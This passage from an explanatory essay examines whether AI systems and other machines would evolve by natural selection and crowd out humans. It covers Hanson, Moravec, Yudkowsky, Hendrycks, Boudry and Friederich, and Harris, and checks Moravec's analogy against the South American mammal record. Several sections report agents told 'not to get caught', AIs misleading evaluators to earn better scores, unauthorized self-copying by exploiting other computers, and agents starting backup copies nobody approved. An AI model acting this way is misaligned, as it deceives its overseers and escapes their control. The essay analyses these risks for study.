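- Technology has stopped improving, and everyone has access to the same designs.
- The wave has traveled long enough for slower strategies to fall behind.

Speed is so valuable because colonies have no property rights to stars they haven't reached. If a colony could reserve a star and arrive whenever it liked, it would lose little by traveling slowly and could spend its resources on something else. Hanson thought such rights would be especially hard to enforce against seeds moving at a large fraction of the speed of light.

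Colonists who fall behind the front inherit their ancestors' preferences, so they hurry to catch up instead of building anything that lasts. They use whatever supports rapid growth and ignore the rest. Hanson compares the wave to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves the slow-burning trunks. On a mailing list in March 1998, Wei Dai asked whether the pressure for speed would apply only at the borders between regions, so that their interiors might stay relatively untouched. Hanson (1998) replied that he doubted they would stay untouched for long, but that someone would have to work out a model to find out.

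The outcome could happen without anyone wanting it. The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Guive Assadi on Whether Humanity Will Choose Its Future* describes rapid space colonization as one way humanity could reach a future that nobody deliberately chose.

A strong government could prevent the race, but only if it acted early. Hanson (2008), in *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, explains that while the region around Earth is still growing quickly, richer and more advanced expeditions can overrun any colonists who break the rules. Once growth there slows, the fastest colonists can get too far ahead for anyone at home to influence them. He was cautious about the argument as a whole, which requires colonists' dispositions to vary enough, stay stable enough and compete for enough generations. He gave at least a 5 percent chance that his assumptions would apply well to at least 5 percent of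 our descendants in a million years.

### Limits to expansion and the advantage of defenders

Settlers in space would eventually run out of room, as the lunar factories would. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume that settlers from Earth can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population growing by a steady percentage would eventually outgrow it.

What happens next depends on whether machines can take resources from each other. Suppose that the population in the growth example fills all the available room once it has grown a thousandfold, and that no machine can displace another. Growth then stops after about 139 periods, when the faster lineage makes up only about 12 percent of the population. The slower types keep most of the space because they started with most of it.

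If machines can take resources from each other, selection continues even when none are left unclaimed. Moravec expected this. *Bodies, Robots, Minds* describes the frontier as a "boundless land rush", but behind it established neighbors block each other's growth. An Ex there competes by outwitting its neighbors and by rebuilding its own matter into smaller and faster computing parts. Selection would then favor efficiency and power over neighbors more than expansion. This could be worse for humans than an open frontier, because machines could gain resources only by taking them from whoever already held them.

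In his 2008 chapter, Hanson assumed that defenders would usually win. Interstellar travel takes so many resources that attackers would use more in capturing even a moderately developed colony than they would gain. The first settlers could then keep their star indefinitely, and the race would determine who they were but not how they lived afterward. A colony could leave a few members behind with almost no loss of speed, and they could fill the region and live however they preferred. The space behind the wave would therefore be full of settled colonies, instead of mostly abandoned as in the 1998 account.

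Selection plays an even smaller role in *Space races* (2018), by Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Sandberg contrasted Hanson's many short hops with a plan to send probes directly to distant galaxies, which involves so few generations that selection has little time to work. He assumed that invasion would not be worthwhile, because defenders could destroy their resources before losing them. If two groups start at the same time and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources wins, because it can send the same probes to the same places faster.

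The gain from burning more resources is also limited. By Sandberg's formula, a group that could convert matter perfectly into energy would have to burn half of its resources to launch the other half at 87 percent of the speed of light. Reaching 99 percent would mean burning about 86 percent of them. On a journey of a billion light-years, waiting a year to launch is worthwhile if it raises the speed by about a billionth of the speed of light. Under these conditions, a rich and patient civilization could claim most of what is within reach, even if others were more eager to expand.

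The defender's advantage that Hanson describes would not protect humans on Earth, because it requires attackers and defenders to have the same technology and to live light-years apart. The Exes would live in our solar system, and Moravec expected them to develop faster than the regulated economy on Earth. In *Bodies, Robots, Minds* he calls the robots that guard the planet conservative and "somewhat backward", and he expects them to be helpless when the Exes' expansion reaches them. To defend the Earth, people would need machines that kept pace with the Exes, so they would have to accept much of the growth they had hoped to keep off the planet.

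## Whether designed machines would evolve by natural selection

The fast lineage in the growth example took over because its descendants inherited its advantage. Real machines might not inherit such advantages, because engineers can copy a design exactly, change it beyond recognition or abandon it. Moravec's argument depends more on the assumption that machines inherit advantages than on any other step. If machines do not pass on their differences, competition can still eliminate some of them, but it will not make later machines better at expanding.

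### The Price equation

Around 1970 George Price, an American who had taught himself population genetics in London, found an equation that separates the effect of selection on a population from the effect of inheritance. In words, the change in the average value of a trait from one generation to the next is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. In symbols:

Δz̄ = Cov(w/w̄, z) + E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)]

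Here z is a parent's value of the trait, w is the parent's fitness, z′ is the average value among its offspring, and a bar marks the average for the whole population.

The selection term, Cov(w/w̄, z), is the covariance between the trait and relative fitness. It is positive if parents with more of the trait leave more offspring, and zero if all parents have the same trait value or leave the same number of offspring. The transmission term, E[(w/w̄)(z′ − z)], is the average difference in the trait between offspring and their parents, weighted by each parent's number of offspring. It is zero if copying is perfect.

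In the growth example, z is 1 for machines in the fast lineage and 0 for the rest, so z̄ is the lineage's share of the population. The fast machines multiply by 1.07 in each period and the others by 1.05, and the average at the start is 1.0502. The selection term is then 0.01 × 0.99 × 0.02 / 1.0502, or about 0.00019, which raises the lineage's share from 1 percent to about 1.019 percent. If 2 percent of the fast machines' descendants lose the trait in each period, through faulty copying or because somebody redesigns them, the transmission term is about −0.00020. This is slightly larger in magnitude than the selection term, so the share falls.

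### Yudkowsky's objection

Supporters of the evolutionary argument often treat selection as inescapable. Perry Metzger, for example, compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravitation. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who writes about the dangers of AI, replied that the important question is how much selection there would be. In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), he used the Price equation to argue that companies and self-copying nanodevices would hardly evolve, for opposite reasons.

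Companies copy themselves too inaccurately for the effects of natural selection to accumulate for long. Much of a company's character comes from its leaders, and a chief executive cannot be copied into a division that the company spins off. If a company's great-great-grandchildren barely resemble it, selection can accumulate over no more than about four generations. DNA is copied with about one error per 100 million bases in each generation, so a gene with a 3 percent advantage can last through the 768 generations it needs to spread. The objection applies to Moravec, who described selection among robot companies and their orphaned divisions. He could answer that Exes deliberately leave their constitutions unquestioned, but those constitutions would have to be far more stable than the character of any human company.

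Nanodevices, machines built atom by atom, would copy themselves too accurately to evolve by natural selection. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organization, had suggested encrypting their instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble the whole set. All the working devices would then have identical instructions. Damage to a device's body would usually not be inherited, because its offspring would get a fresh copy of the original instructions. Yudkowsky allowed for one exception, in which a robot arm with a missing carbon atom might build arms with the same fault. But even a helpful fault might only reduce the copying time from 1,000 seconds to 999.99999, an advantage of one part in 100 million.

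Ordinary error checking can make copying almost as exact. Suppose that one copy in five contains an error, and that each machine tests its copy against a 64-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the original. A random error passes this test about once in 2⁶⁴ (18 billion billion) times, so an undetected change happens about once in 10²⁰ copies. A machine whose line doubled 40 times would have about 10¹² copies. The chance of even one variant among them would be about 10¹²/10²⁰, or one in 100 million, and that variant would probably not work.

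Yudkowsky added that once a growing population has used up its materials, selection can continue only if many members keep dying and new ones replace them. He concluded that evolution produces complex adaptations only where there is substantial variation, accurate long-term inheritance and frequent birth, all sustained over many generations.

A reader replied beneath the post that selection can be dangerous without producing anything complex. The reader's example was nanodevices that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If one device loses the circuit and its offspring inherit the loss, a single step of selection is enough to start runaway growth. The reader thought Hanson's colonists were similar, because an initially rare type can come to dominate the frontier. This reply preserves much of Moravec's argument, because Exes would get their complex machinery from design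 and selection would only have to sort the existing types. Exact copying would even help, since the offspring of an expanding type would expand too, but there must be different types to begin with.

### Variety by design

AI developers supply that variety deliberately. They train many versions of a model, test them and keep the best. Customers then adapt the released model with instructions, stored memories and fine-tuning, which is further training on their own examples. Developers also attach adapters, small files that adjust a model's weights, and merge models by combining their weights. A computer can copy each variant exactly, so a variant lasts as long as anyone keeps copying it.

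A language model can also produce heritable variation by itself. In *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026), a model wrote a "genome" that built and trained an offspring, which then wrote out the genome for the next generation. Mutations passed down through several generations. The experimenters supplied the computing environment, much as a host cell supplies the machinery that a virus needs. Some populations set their mutation rate to zero, after which they copied themselves perfectly and stopped evolving. Models that reproduced by teaching their offspring, instead of copying their weights, were at a large disadvantage and passed on much less of their knowledge.

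Whether a lineage could stop varying and still survive depends on its environment. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) models agents that control how much effort they put into searching for new variants after a lasting change in their environment. Because variants take effort to produce, there is a best number to produce in each generation. An exact copier might do well in a stable environment, but rivals that kept improving could overtake it.

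Exact copying prevents evolution only if somebody enforces it or nobody gains by experimenting. Companies that sell AI gain a lot by experimenting, so Yudkowsky's objection is much weaker for AI models than for encrypted nanodevices.

### Hendrycks's revival of the argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organization, revived the evolutionary argument as chatbots began to spread. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behavior. He concluded that the most influential AIs would probably be selfish and have no motivation to cooperate with humans.

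He illustrated this with a story about competing companies that give their AI agents different goals and limits. A careful company tells its agent not to break the law, while a less careful one tells its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it generally does better, and companies with weaker designs copy the stronger ones. As months pass without an obvious mistake, companies stop checking what their agents do and give them access to bank accounts and the power to hire and fire. Eventually AIs develop the next AIs, and those with the fewest restrictions improve fastest and drift furthest from what their designers intended.

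The story meets all three conditions for natural selection: the agents vary, new agents resemble old ones, and some kinds spread more than others. Moravec had placed unchecked selection in space, but Hendrycks placed it in the ordinary economy. His AIs are software, so they can multiply without new factories or asteroids. Animals sometimes help relatives, which share their genes, and partners that can return the favor. Hendrycks doubted that either reason for cooperating would protect humans from AIs that surpassed them in every ability.

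Hendrycks's argument about speed is weaker. He wrote that AIs might modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, so that millions or billions of generations could pass within a human lifetime. But fast redesign can also erase the traits that selection has favored. If each version differs greatly from the last, these AIs are more like Yudkowsky's companies than like bacteria, and selection may produce very little cumulative change. For the argument to work, a few traits, such as a willingness to break the law, would have to survive all the redesigns.

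### Domesticated and feral AI

In *The Selfish Machine?* (2025), the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accepted that AI development may meet the minimal conditions for natural selection, but denied that this reveals much about what AIs will be like. They relied on a framework by Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher of biology, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" whose dimensions include how accurately parents copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects on fitness, and how far success depends on an individual's own features instead of luck. Some populations are textbook cases of Darwinian evolution, while others are marginal, such as empires, which grow at different rates but do not clearly have offspring.

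The following comparison draws mostly on their paper.

| Dimension | Typical animal population | AI models under human control |
|---|---|---|
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Often large, including whole new designs |
| Inheritance | From one or two parents | From many sources, including competitors |
| Source of variation | Random mutation and recombination | Mostly deliberate design |
| Selection | Blind | Developers, customers and regulators choose |

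Boudry and Friederich considered the last row the most important. They accused Hendrycks of changing definitions partway through his argument. He used a minimal definition of natural selection, which also covers breeding by humans, but his conclusion about selfishness follows only for blind selection. Breeders have made many kinds of dogs meek and obedient by stopping aggressive ones from reproducing. This breeding meets the minimal definition, because the dogs varied, inherited their traits and left different numbers of puppies, but it made them less selfish.

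On this view, AI remains domesticated as long as humans control its reproduction, and becomes feral if it escapes that control. Boudry and Friederich agreed with Hendrycks that feral AIs competing for resources could be a grave danger. They added that domesticated AI is not necessarily safe, since an army could breed AIs for killing as people have bred dogs for fighting.

They also doubted that competition between companies would undermine human control. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, because passengers care about safety and regulators enforce it. Nuclear power has become safer too. They acknowledged that AI differs from both, because it has so many uses that regulators may not foresee every danger, and because even its developers do not fully understand how it works inside. But they argued that people can improve something without that understanding, as farmers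 did with crops and animals long before anyone knew about DNA.

A remark by Darwin, which Boudry and Friederich quote for another purpose, weakens the comparison: "Man can act only on external and visible characters." Everyone notices a plane crash, but a breeder cannot select against a fault that never shows up in a test. Boudry and Friederich did consider AIs that hide selfish motives from their evaluators. They replied that such AIs would already have to be selfish, so the argument would assume its own conclusion. Their reply leaves out the simpler possibility that a habit of misleading evaluators could spread merely because it earns better scores, whether or not the AI is selfish.

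They also argued that even AIs outside human control might avoid blind selection, because they could plan their own evolution. This is plausible for a single AI with no serious rivals. With many equally able AIs, Moravec's point about limited foresight would still apply, since none of them could be sure which plans would succeed against the others.

### The dispute over evolvable AI

In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning, *Evolvable AI*, in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They used the title's term for AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can themselves evolve. In their breeder scenario, humans set the standards for success and decide which systems to copy. In their ecosystem scenario, an open environment determines which systems survive and are copied, and human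 control erodes.

They concluded from decades of experiments with digital evolution that selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems. A well-known example is Tierra, a simulation that the ecologist Thomas Ray built around 1990. Ray started it with an 80-instruction program that copied itself, with occasional random changes. Soon, much shorter programs appeared that could not copy themselves and used their neighbors' copying instructions. Nobody had designed these parasites, and they were far too simple to have motives.

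The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institution in Hungary, emphasizes in its account of the paper that evolvable AI could inherit acquired traits, as Farmer and Belin had expected intelligent machines to do. In the Price equation, this Lamarckian evolution appears as a transmission term that raises fitness, because offspring are better than their parents even before selection. Such evolution could be very fast, but its direction would depend largely on who or what designed the improvements. The inheritance of acquired traits therefore supports the warning that machines would evolve quickly more than the warning that they would become selfish.

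Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggested that evolvable AI could be a new major transition in evolution. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) counts only seven or eight earlier ones in nearly 4 billion years. The three researchers proposed restricting replication, treating model variants as genetic material and changing selection pressures so that deception does not pay. Above all, they want humans to have complete, central control over AI reproduction. That would be very hard to achieve, because anyone can already download, alter and redistribute the weights of openly released models.

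Boudry replied in May with an essay in Quillette, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026). He agreed that people who worry about AI should take Darwinian evolution seriously, but thought the ecosystem scenario was further away than the three researchers suggested. In his view, everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. He recalls in *What Does AI Want?* that he condensed the essay into a commentary for the same journal.

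Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered in July, in *Reply to Boudry*, that breeding can go wrong too. People can judge a very complex system only by its behavior, so their tests may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a failure happens once in a million uses, 10,000 tests have only a 1 percent chance of revealing it, while a billion uses will produce about a thousand failures. They also pointed out that AI systems had already copied themselves without explicit instructions, and had made unauthorized copies by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. They conceded that evolution had not caused this, but thought the copying could make an ecosystem scenario possible.

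In the rest of their reply, they argue that governments should act as a precaution, before the evidence is complete, because experts disagree about the danger and the worst outcome might be the collapse of human society. This is a good reason to restrict replication, but not evidence that uncontrolled evolution is close. Boudry seems right that people still control most AI reproduction, though this control gives only limited protection, as Müller and colleagues argue.

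### Harris's model of AIs that design their successors

Kenneth Harris, a neuroscientist at University College London, studied the limits of that protection mathematically in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026). In his model, AIs design their own successors, while humans decide how much computing power to give each AI's descendants. That allocation is the AI's fitness, so the model describes a breeder scenario.

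Harris began with a result that the biologist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. If the trait in the Price equation is fitness itself and there is no mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by its variance divided by its mean. Variance is never negative, so average fitness cannot fall. Mutation removes this guarantee, but DNA mutations are small, random and roughly reversible, which allows a population to settle into a balance between mutation and selection. An AI, by contrast, might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it.

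Harris replaced random mutation with an endlessly branching tree of programs. Each program's branches lead to the successors it might design, and each branch has a probability. No branch leads back to an earlier program, because there are so many possible programs that an old design would practically never recur. Humans control the programs' fitness but not the branches.

Fitness does not necessarily rise in this model. In the simplest case, the tree does not branch, so each program has only one possible successor. If every successor is less fit than the program before it, fitness can fall toward zero, because humans have no alternative to choose.

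A program's long-run success depends on its "lineage exponent", the average factor by which its line of descendants multiplies each generation. If Z(s) is the size of the line after s generations, the exponent is the limit of Z(s)^(1/s) as s grows. Suppose program A triples at first, but all its descendants multiply by only 1.5, while program B only replaces itself at first, but all its descendants double. B has the higher exponent, 2 compared with 1.5, so its line eventually takes over. It is slightly larger than A's after five generations and almost 80 times as large after twenty.

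Harris then looked for conditions that would make fitness rise. The main one, "η-locking", requires every program to have at least a fixed probability η (eta) of producing a locked copy of itself, which has the same fitness and makes only exact copies from then on. If fitness has an upper limit, average fitness then approaches the highest value that the programs can reach, because locked copies preserve each better design and multiply faster than the worse ones. A weaker condition, that every program has at least probability η of producing a successor as fit as itself, guarantees only a minimum for long-run growth, which is a tenth of the highest reachable fitness if η is 10 percent.

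Exact copying stops new variants from arising by accident, as Yudkowsky's objection holds, but it also stops good ones from disappearing, which is the purpose of locking. The language models that switched off their mutations had in effect locked themselves. A population with some locked lineages and some experimental ones could both find better designs and keep them.

Harris's result about deception is the most troubling for Boudry and Friederich. He treated fitness as the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators. If the two vary independently, η-locking and limited fitness drive both toward their maximum. Suppose honest and deceptive programs are equally capable, but evaluators overrate the deceptive ones, so these multiply by 1.12 per generation and the honest ones by 1.10. If one program in a thousand is deceptive at the start, deceptive programs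 become the majority after 384 generations. This happens even though humans control every allocation, and it doesn't require any program to have a selfish motive.

Harris suggested basing reproduction on objective measures, such as performance on a well-defined computing task. AIs might still exploit flaws in the measure, but they would no longer gain specifically by deceiving people. Even high average fitness would not guarantee safety if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe.

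The programs in Harris's model cannot communicate, form coalitions or adapt to one another, and its human evaluators do not learn from experience. The model also excludes merging, although developers already merge models and borrow one another's ideas, so a real AI can descend from several others. Harris has shown that selection under human control can favor deception, but his model does not estimate how strongly real evaluation favors it.

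### How to tell whether AIs are evolving by themselves

Boudry and his critics agree that the greatest danger would begin when AIs reproduced and evolved without human control. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed that regulators look for five properties in an AI system and the software around it:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
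- Changes to its instructions, memories, tools or code persist.
- It can produce variants, for example by rewriting itself or merging with other models.
- Rewards, sales, survival or success at evading controls favor some variants over others.
- It has access to outside resources, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots.

They also want developers of powerful agents to keep lineage records, which would show where each variant's instructions, memories and adapters came from.

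A system with all five properties could evolve, but proving that a population was evolving by itself would require evidence from several generations of copies. Investigators would need to find copies that nobody had ordered, running on computers that nobody had assigned to them. The copies would have to differ in heritable ways that affected how many copies each one left, and the successful traits would have to keep spreading without humans selecting them.

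Suppose investigators find 10,000 agents, 200 of which carry a changed instruction to start backup copies of themselves. After ten rounds of copying there are 50,000 agents, and 10,000 of them carry the instruction. Carriers have increased 50-fold and other agents about fourfold. If the lineage records show that developers chose the carriers for wider use, the increase results from breeding. If agents from other lineages picked up the instruction, the increase belongs in the transmission term. But if the new carriers descend from the original 200 and no person approved the copying, the population is evolving without human selection.

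## The comparison with South American mammals

Even if machines evolve and the expanding kinds become common, humans might go on living beside them. Moravec therefore needed a reason to think that the losers of a competition die out. In the passage that Joy quoted, he supports his rule about superior competitors with a single example from paleontology, the meeting of the mammals of North and South America.

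He makes four claims about it. Ten million years ago, when water separated the continents, the mammals of South America were marsupials, including "pouched equivalents of rats, deers, and tigers". The placental mammals of the north were superior because their metabolisms, reproductive systems and nervous systems worked slightly better. After the isthmus of Panama rose, they eliminated almost all the southern marsupials. This took "only a few thousand years". (Placental mothers nourish their young in the womb until a late stage, while marsupials give birth early and many carry their young in a pouch.)

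This event, which paleontologists call the Great American Biotic Interchange, did leave northern mammals in a strong position. Carrillo, Faurby and colleagues (2020) report in *Disproportionate extinction of South American mammals* that 45 percent of the mammal genera (groups of closely related species) now living in South America descend from northern immigrants. But most of Moravec's account of how this happened is wrong.

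### An exchange that took millions of years

*Formation of the Isthmus of Panama* (2016), a review of geological, fossil and genetic evidence, dates the land bridge to about 2.8 million years ago. Some researchers prefer an earlier date. Stange, Sánchez-Villagra and colleagues used sea catfish DNA to argue that the isthmus closed in the Miocene, which ended 5.3 million years ago (*Bayesian Divergence-Time Estimation with Genome-Wide Single-Nucleotide Polymorphism Data of Sea Catfishes (Ariidae)*, 2018). An older bridge would make Moravec's timescale even less plausible, because North and South American mammals would have had longer to mix.

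Some animals crossed before the land bridge was complete. According to *In the Wake of Invasion*, ground sloths reached North America about 9 million years ago, and a relative of the raccoon reached South America about 7.3 million years ago. *Reviewing the Great American Biotic Interchange* (Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) collected 325 records of plants and animals that crossed, most of them mammals. The earliest crossings date from about 23 million years ago. Crossings became continuous about 15 million years ago and were most frequent in the last 3 to 5 million years, as the climate cooled.

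Some large southern mammals survived alongside northern ones until more than 2 million years after the land bridge opened. *Smilodon sabertooth bite marks, new perspectives on prey-predator models* dates the disappearance of *Toxodon* and *Macrauchenia*, two big hoofed animals from old South American families, to between 12,900 and 11,700 years ago. People had also spread through the continent by then, and researchers still disagree about whether hunting, climate change or both killed off the large mammals. This extinction came much later than the interchange and fits "a few thousand years" far better.

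### Few of the southern mammals were marsupials

South America's equivalents of deer were hoofed placentals. Its sloths, anteaters, armadillos, monkeys and rodents were also placentals, and the ancestors of the monkeys and many of the rodents had come from Africa. The true marsupials were mostly small animals such as opossums, and more than a hundred species of opossum still live there.

Moravec's "tigers" come closest to his description. For most of the last 65 million years, South America's main mammal predators were the sparassodonts, which ranged from the size of a rat to more than 200 kilograms. One of the last, *Thylacosmilus*, had saber teeth. Sparassodonts were close relatives of marsupials, though paleontologists no longer classify them as marsupials.

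Southern mammals also succeeded in the north. Carrillo and colleagues list 9 southern genera of sloths and anteaters in North America during the early and middle Pleistocene (2.6 million to 126,000 years ago), along with 5 of armadillos and their relatives and 4 of rodents. One species each of armadillo, porcupine and opossum still lives in the United States. About 10 percent of North American mammal genera have southern ancestors, or 37 percent if Central America is included. In Panama the share is 57 percent. The northern advantage was therefore much weaker in the tropics than in the cooler regions that supply most of the fossils.

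### Whether northern carnivores displaced the sparassodonts

From the 1950s to the 1970s, several leading paleontologists thought that northern carnivores had outcompeted the sparassodonts, so Moravec was repeating a respectable view. But critics had been questioning it since 1977, and later research has found strong evidence against it.

Prevosti, Forasiepi and Zimicz (2011), in *The Evolution of the Cenozoic Terrestrial Mammalian Predator Guild in South America*, tested the idea by counting the known species of both groups in each period. They also estimated each species' size and diet, judging diet by how much of a molar was grinding surface, since strict meat eaters have molars made for slicing. If competition had caused the extinction, similar predators from the two groups should have lived at the same time.

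| Period | Sparassodont species | Northern carnivore species | Diet of the northern carnivores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early Miocene | 11 | 0 | |
| Late Miocene | 7 | 4 | All small omnivores |
| Early Pliocene | 2 | 1 | A small omnivore |
| Middle Pliocene | 2 | 3 | All omnivores, two of them large |
| Late Pliocene | 0 | 3 | One strict meat eater, a small one |
| Early Pleistocene | 0 | 19 | Twelve strict meat eaters |

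Sparassodonts and northern carnivores overlapped in time, but nearly all the late sparassodonts were strict meat eaters, while the northern carnivores of the same periods ate a mixed diet. About 800,000 years separate the last small sparassodont from the first small northern carnivore with a similar diet. The gap between *Thylacosmilus* and the saber-toothed cat *Smilodon* is 1.2 to 2 million years. Prevosti and colleagues concluded that the northern carnivores had filled ecological roles that were already empty.

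Gaps in the fossil record can mislead, and periods with more fossil sites tend to have more known species. But collectors have searched the richest middle Pliocene beds for more than a century without finding a northern cat.

In *The multicausal twilight of South American native mammalian predators (Metatheria, Sparassodonta)*, Tarquini, Ladevèze and Prevosti (2022) used the fossils of 66 sparassodont species to estimate how fast new species appeared and existing ones died out. Extinctions began to outpace new species about 17 million years ago, some 10 million years before the first northern carnivore arrived, and the extinction rate did not rise when it arrived. The number of northern carnivore species had no detectable effect on either rate. The decline coincided with a loss of prey, a cooling climate and the rise of the Andes, which dried out much of the continent. Because these changes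 happened together, it is hard to tell how much each one mattered.

Part of Moravec's explanation may still be right. Living marsupials depend heavily on available food and water while nursing their young, and they produce body heat differently from placentals. Tarquini and colleagues think such traits made the sparassodonts vulnerable as South America became colder and drier. Their physiology could have contributed to their extinction even without competition.

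The most direct comparison of the saber-toothed predators is also the weakest evidence. Freitas-Oliveira, Lima-Ribeiro and Terribile (2024), in *No evidence for niche competition*, compared the climates in which *Thylacosmilus* and two species of *Smilodon* lived. They found little overlap with one species and much more with the other, which probably never lived in the same area as *Thylacosmilus*. For the main comparison they had only 12 fossils of *Thylacosmilus*, and 10 and 6 of the two cats.

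### Why so many other southern mammals died out

Carrillo and colleagues studied the interchange as a whole, using 19,878 fossil records. They estimated how often genera appeared, died out and crossed between the continents, and corrected for North America having more than five times as many records. The animals crossed at about the same rate in both directions, and immigrants did not produce new genera significantly faster in the south than in the north.

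The difference arose because native genera died out faster in South America. During the Pliocene, from 5.3 to 2.6 million years ago, the extinction rate was 0.32 per genus per million years there and 0.18 in North America. The number of native genera fell by 52 percent in South America and 25 percent in North America. South America therefore had far fewer genera left that could migrate north when crossings peaked in the Pleistocene.

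Northern mammals may still be partly responsible. Carrillo and colleagues suggest that southern hoofed mammals were easy prey for placental carnivores because the two groups had not evolved together. But the table shows almost no strict meat eaters from the north before the Pleistocene, when much of the loss had already happened. Hunting by northern carnivores might better explain why the southern animals never recovered. Other possible causes of the loss are a colder, drier climate and a meteorite that struck the Pampas of Argentina about 3.3 million years ago. In an interview, *QnAs with Juan Carrillo* (Azar, 2020), Carrillo also suggested disease and described the story of less competitive southern mammals as oversimplified.

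### Competitive exclusion

Moravec could drop this example and keep his rule, which resembles the established ecological principle of competitive exclusion. Under this principle, two species limited by the same resource cannot coexist indefinitely. In the 1930s the Russian biologist G. F. Gause grew two species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in the same tubes with the same food, and one always died out. A different pair of species survived together because one fed mainly near the bottom of the tube.

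A standard model of competition shows what makes the difference:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁(1 − (N₁ + aN₂)/K₁)

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂(1 − (N₂ + bN₁)/K₂)

N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of the two species, r₁ and r₂ are their maximum growth rates, and K₁ and K₂ are the numbers the environment could support if each species lived alone. The coefficients a and b measure how much the two species' needs overlap. If b is 0.5, for example, each member of species 1 uses half as much of what species 2 needs as a member of species 2 does.

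Suppose an environment could support 1,000 of species 1 or 900 of species 2. If they need exactly the same things, a and b are both 1. Species 1 grows toward 1,000, which is more than species 2 can withstand, and species 2 dies out. If their needs overlap only by half, a and b are both 0.5, and the populations settle at about 733 and 533. Species 2 survives, with 41 percent fewer members than it would have had alone. In general, both species survive if K₁ is greater than aK₂ and K₂ is greater than bK₁.

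The model assumes that conditions stay the same and that nothing else, such as a predator or disease, limits the stronger species. Real species often escape exclusion by eating prey of different sizes, using different habitats or hunting at different times of day. Established species can also survive for a long time against better-adapted newcomers. Paleontologists use the term "incumbent replacement" when the newcomers take over only after an outside disturbance removes the established species.

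Moravec's rule also depends on what "superior" means. If it means able to eliminate rivals, the rule is true by definition, and we learn nothing about robots from it. If the word means having a better metabolism or nervous system, as in his example, the rule is a factual claim, and the evidence from introduced species is mostly against it.

### What introduced species do

The thousands of species that people have carried to new places provide evidence of how often newcomers drive natives extinct. The ecologists Dov Sax and Steven Gaines concluded in 2008 that introduced predators had wiped out many island animals, but that competition from introduced plants had driven few native plants extinct. New Zealand has about 2,000 native plant species and a similar number of foreign ones growing wild, yet only a handful of the natives have died out. "Almost never survive" is therefore a poor description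 of what has happened so far, though more extinctions may follow, because a plant species can decline for centuries before the last plant dies.

Predators can wipe out species much faster. *Investigating the Causes of an Extinction Catastrophe*, a 2026 study of Australian mammals, estimated that the last records of native species came an average of 41 years after cats arrived and 4 years after foxes did. In New South Wales, small marsupials called bettongs vanished from each district within five years of the fox's arrival. Cats and foxes also compete with some native predators for food, but they did most of this damage by eating native animals. Introduced diseases can be just as destructive. For example, a fungus has killed off many species of frogs.

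Moravec thought robots would take the matter, energy and space that people live on. This differs from disease, and also from predation, because his robots have no need to eat people.

### Habitat loss as a closer comparison

Moravec mentioned a better example in brackets when he wrote that robots would affect humans as the northern placentals had affected the marsupials, "and as humans have affected countless species". People who clear a forest for farmland may have no interest in the animals there and may not eat the same food, but the animals die out because they have nowhere else to live. Habitat loss of this kind is now the greatest threat to wildlife on land.

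In the competition model, a small overlap in needs might not protect the weaker side. Suppose, using invented figures, that the Earth could support 10 billion people or 100 trillion robots, and that each robot uses a thousandth of what a person needs. At full numbers, the robots would use as much as 100 billion people, ten times what the Earth could supply. Humans would then die out in the model even though each robot took almost nothing from them. The result depends on how many machines there are as well as on how similar their needs are to ours. If selection favors machines that expand, as Moravec argued, the small overlap gives people little protection.

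Habitat loss also shows that displacement does not always lead to extinction. Tigers survive in a small part of their former range, largely because people decided to protect them. Other animals, such as rats and crows, do well in cities because they can live on what people leave behind. The comparison may also be too pessimistic, since humans can influence how robots are designed and what laws they must follow, an influence tigers never had over humans.

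## How a free market could price humans out of existence

In a market, land goes to whoever offers the most for it, so people could lose the land that feeds them without anyone using force. In the passage Joy quoted, robot companies try to outbid each other and only "incidentally" price humans out. People suffer because they need the same resources as the companies but have less to spend.

### Outbidding the farmer

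Suppose a hectare of farmland feeds five people, who each pay $1,000 a year for the food. The farmer can pay at most $5,000 a year in rent, even with no other costs. A robot company could earn $20,000 a year by covering the field with solar panels. A lone company could rent the field for slightly more than $5,000, but when several compete for land, their bids push rents toward $20,000. The farmer can then stay in business only by charging each customer about $4,000 a year. Customers who can't pay that go hungry, possibly without the winning company ever knowing that the field fed people.

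Human buyers have priced each other out in similar ways. In his 2024 essay *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, reposted in 2026, the economics writer Noah Smith mentions the Colorado River, where agribusiness takes most of the water and nearby households sometimes run short. He also mentions a famine that killed millions of people in India in the late 1800s, which growing cash crops may have made worse.

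Moravec had described a nearly opposite problem in 1993. He imagined that robots would take over farming and manufacturing while people earned a living by entertaining one another. Robots don't buy entertainment, so money would flow to their industries and never come back. Prices of basic goods would plummet, and in what he called the "ridiculous extreme" robots would fill warehouses with goods that nobody could afford. His later version is more convincing, because a company that can't sell its food has no reason to keep producing it and would use the land and energy for something profitable instead.

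### Losing wages and losing subsistence

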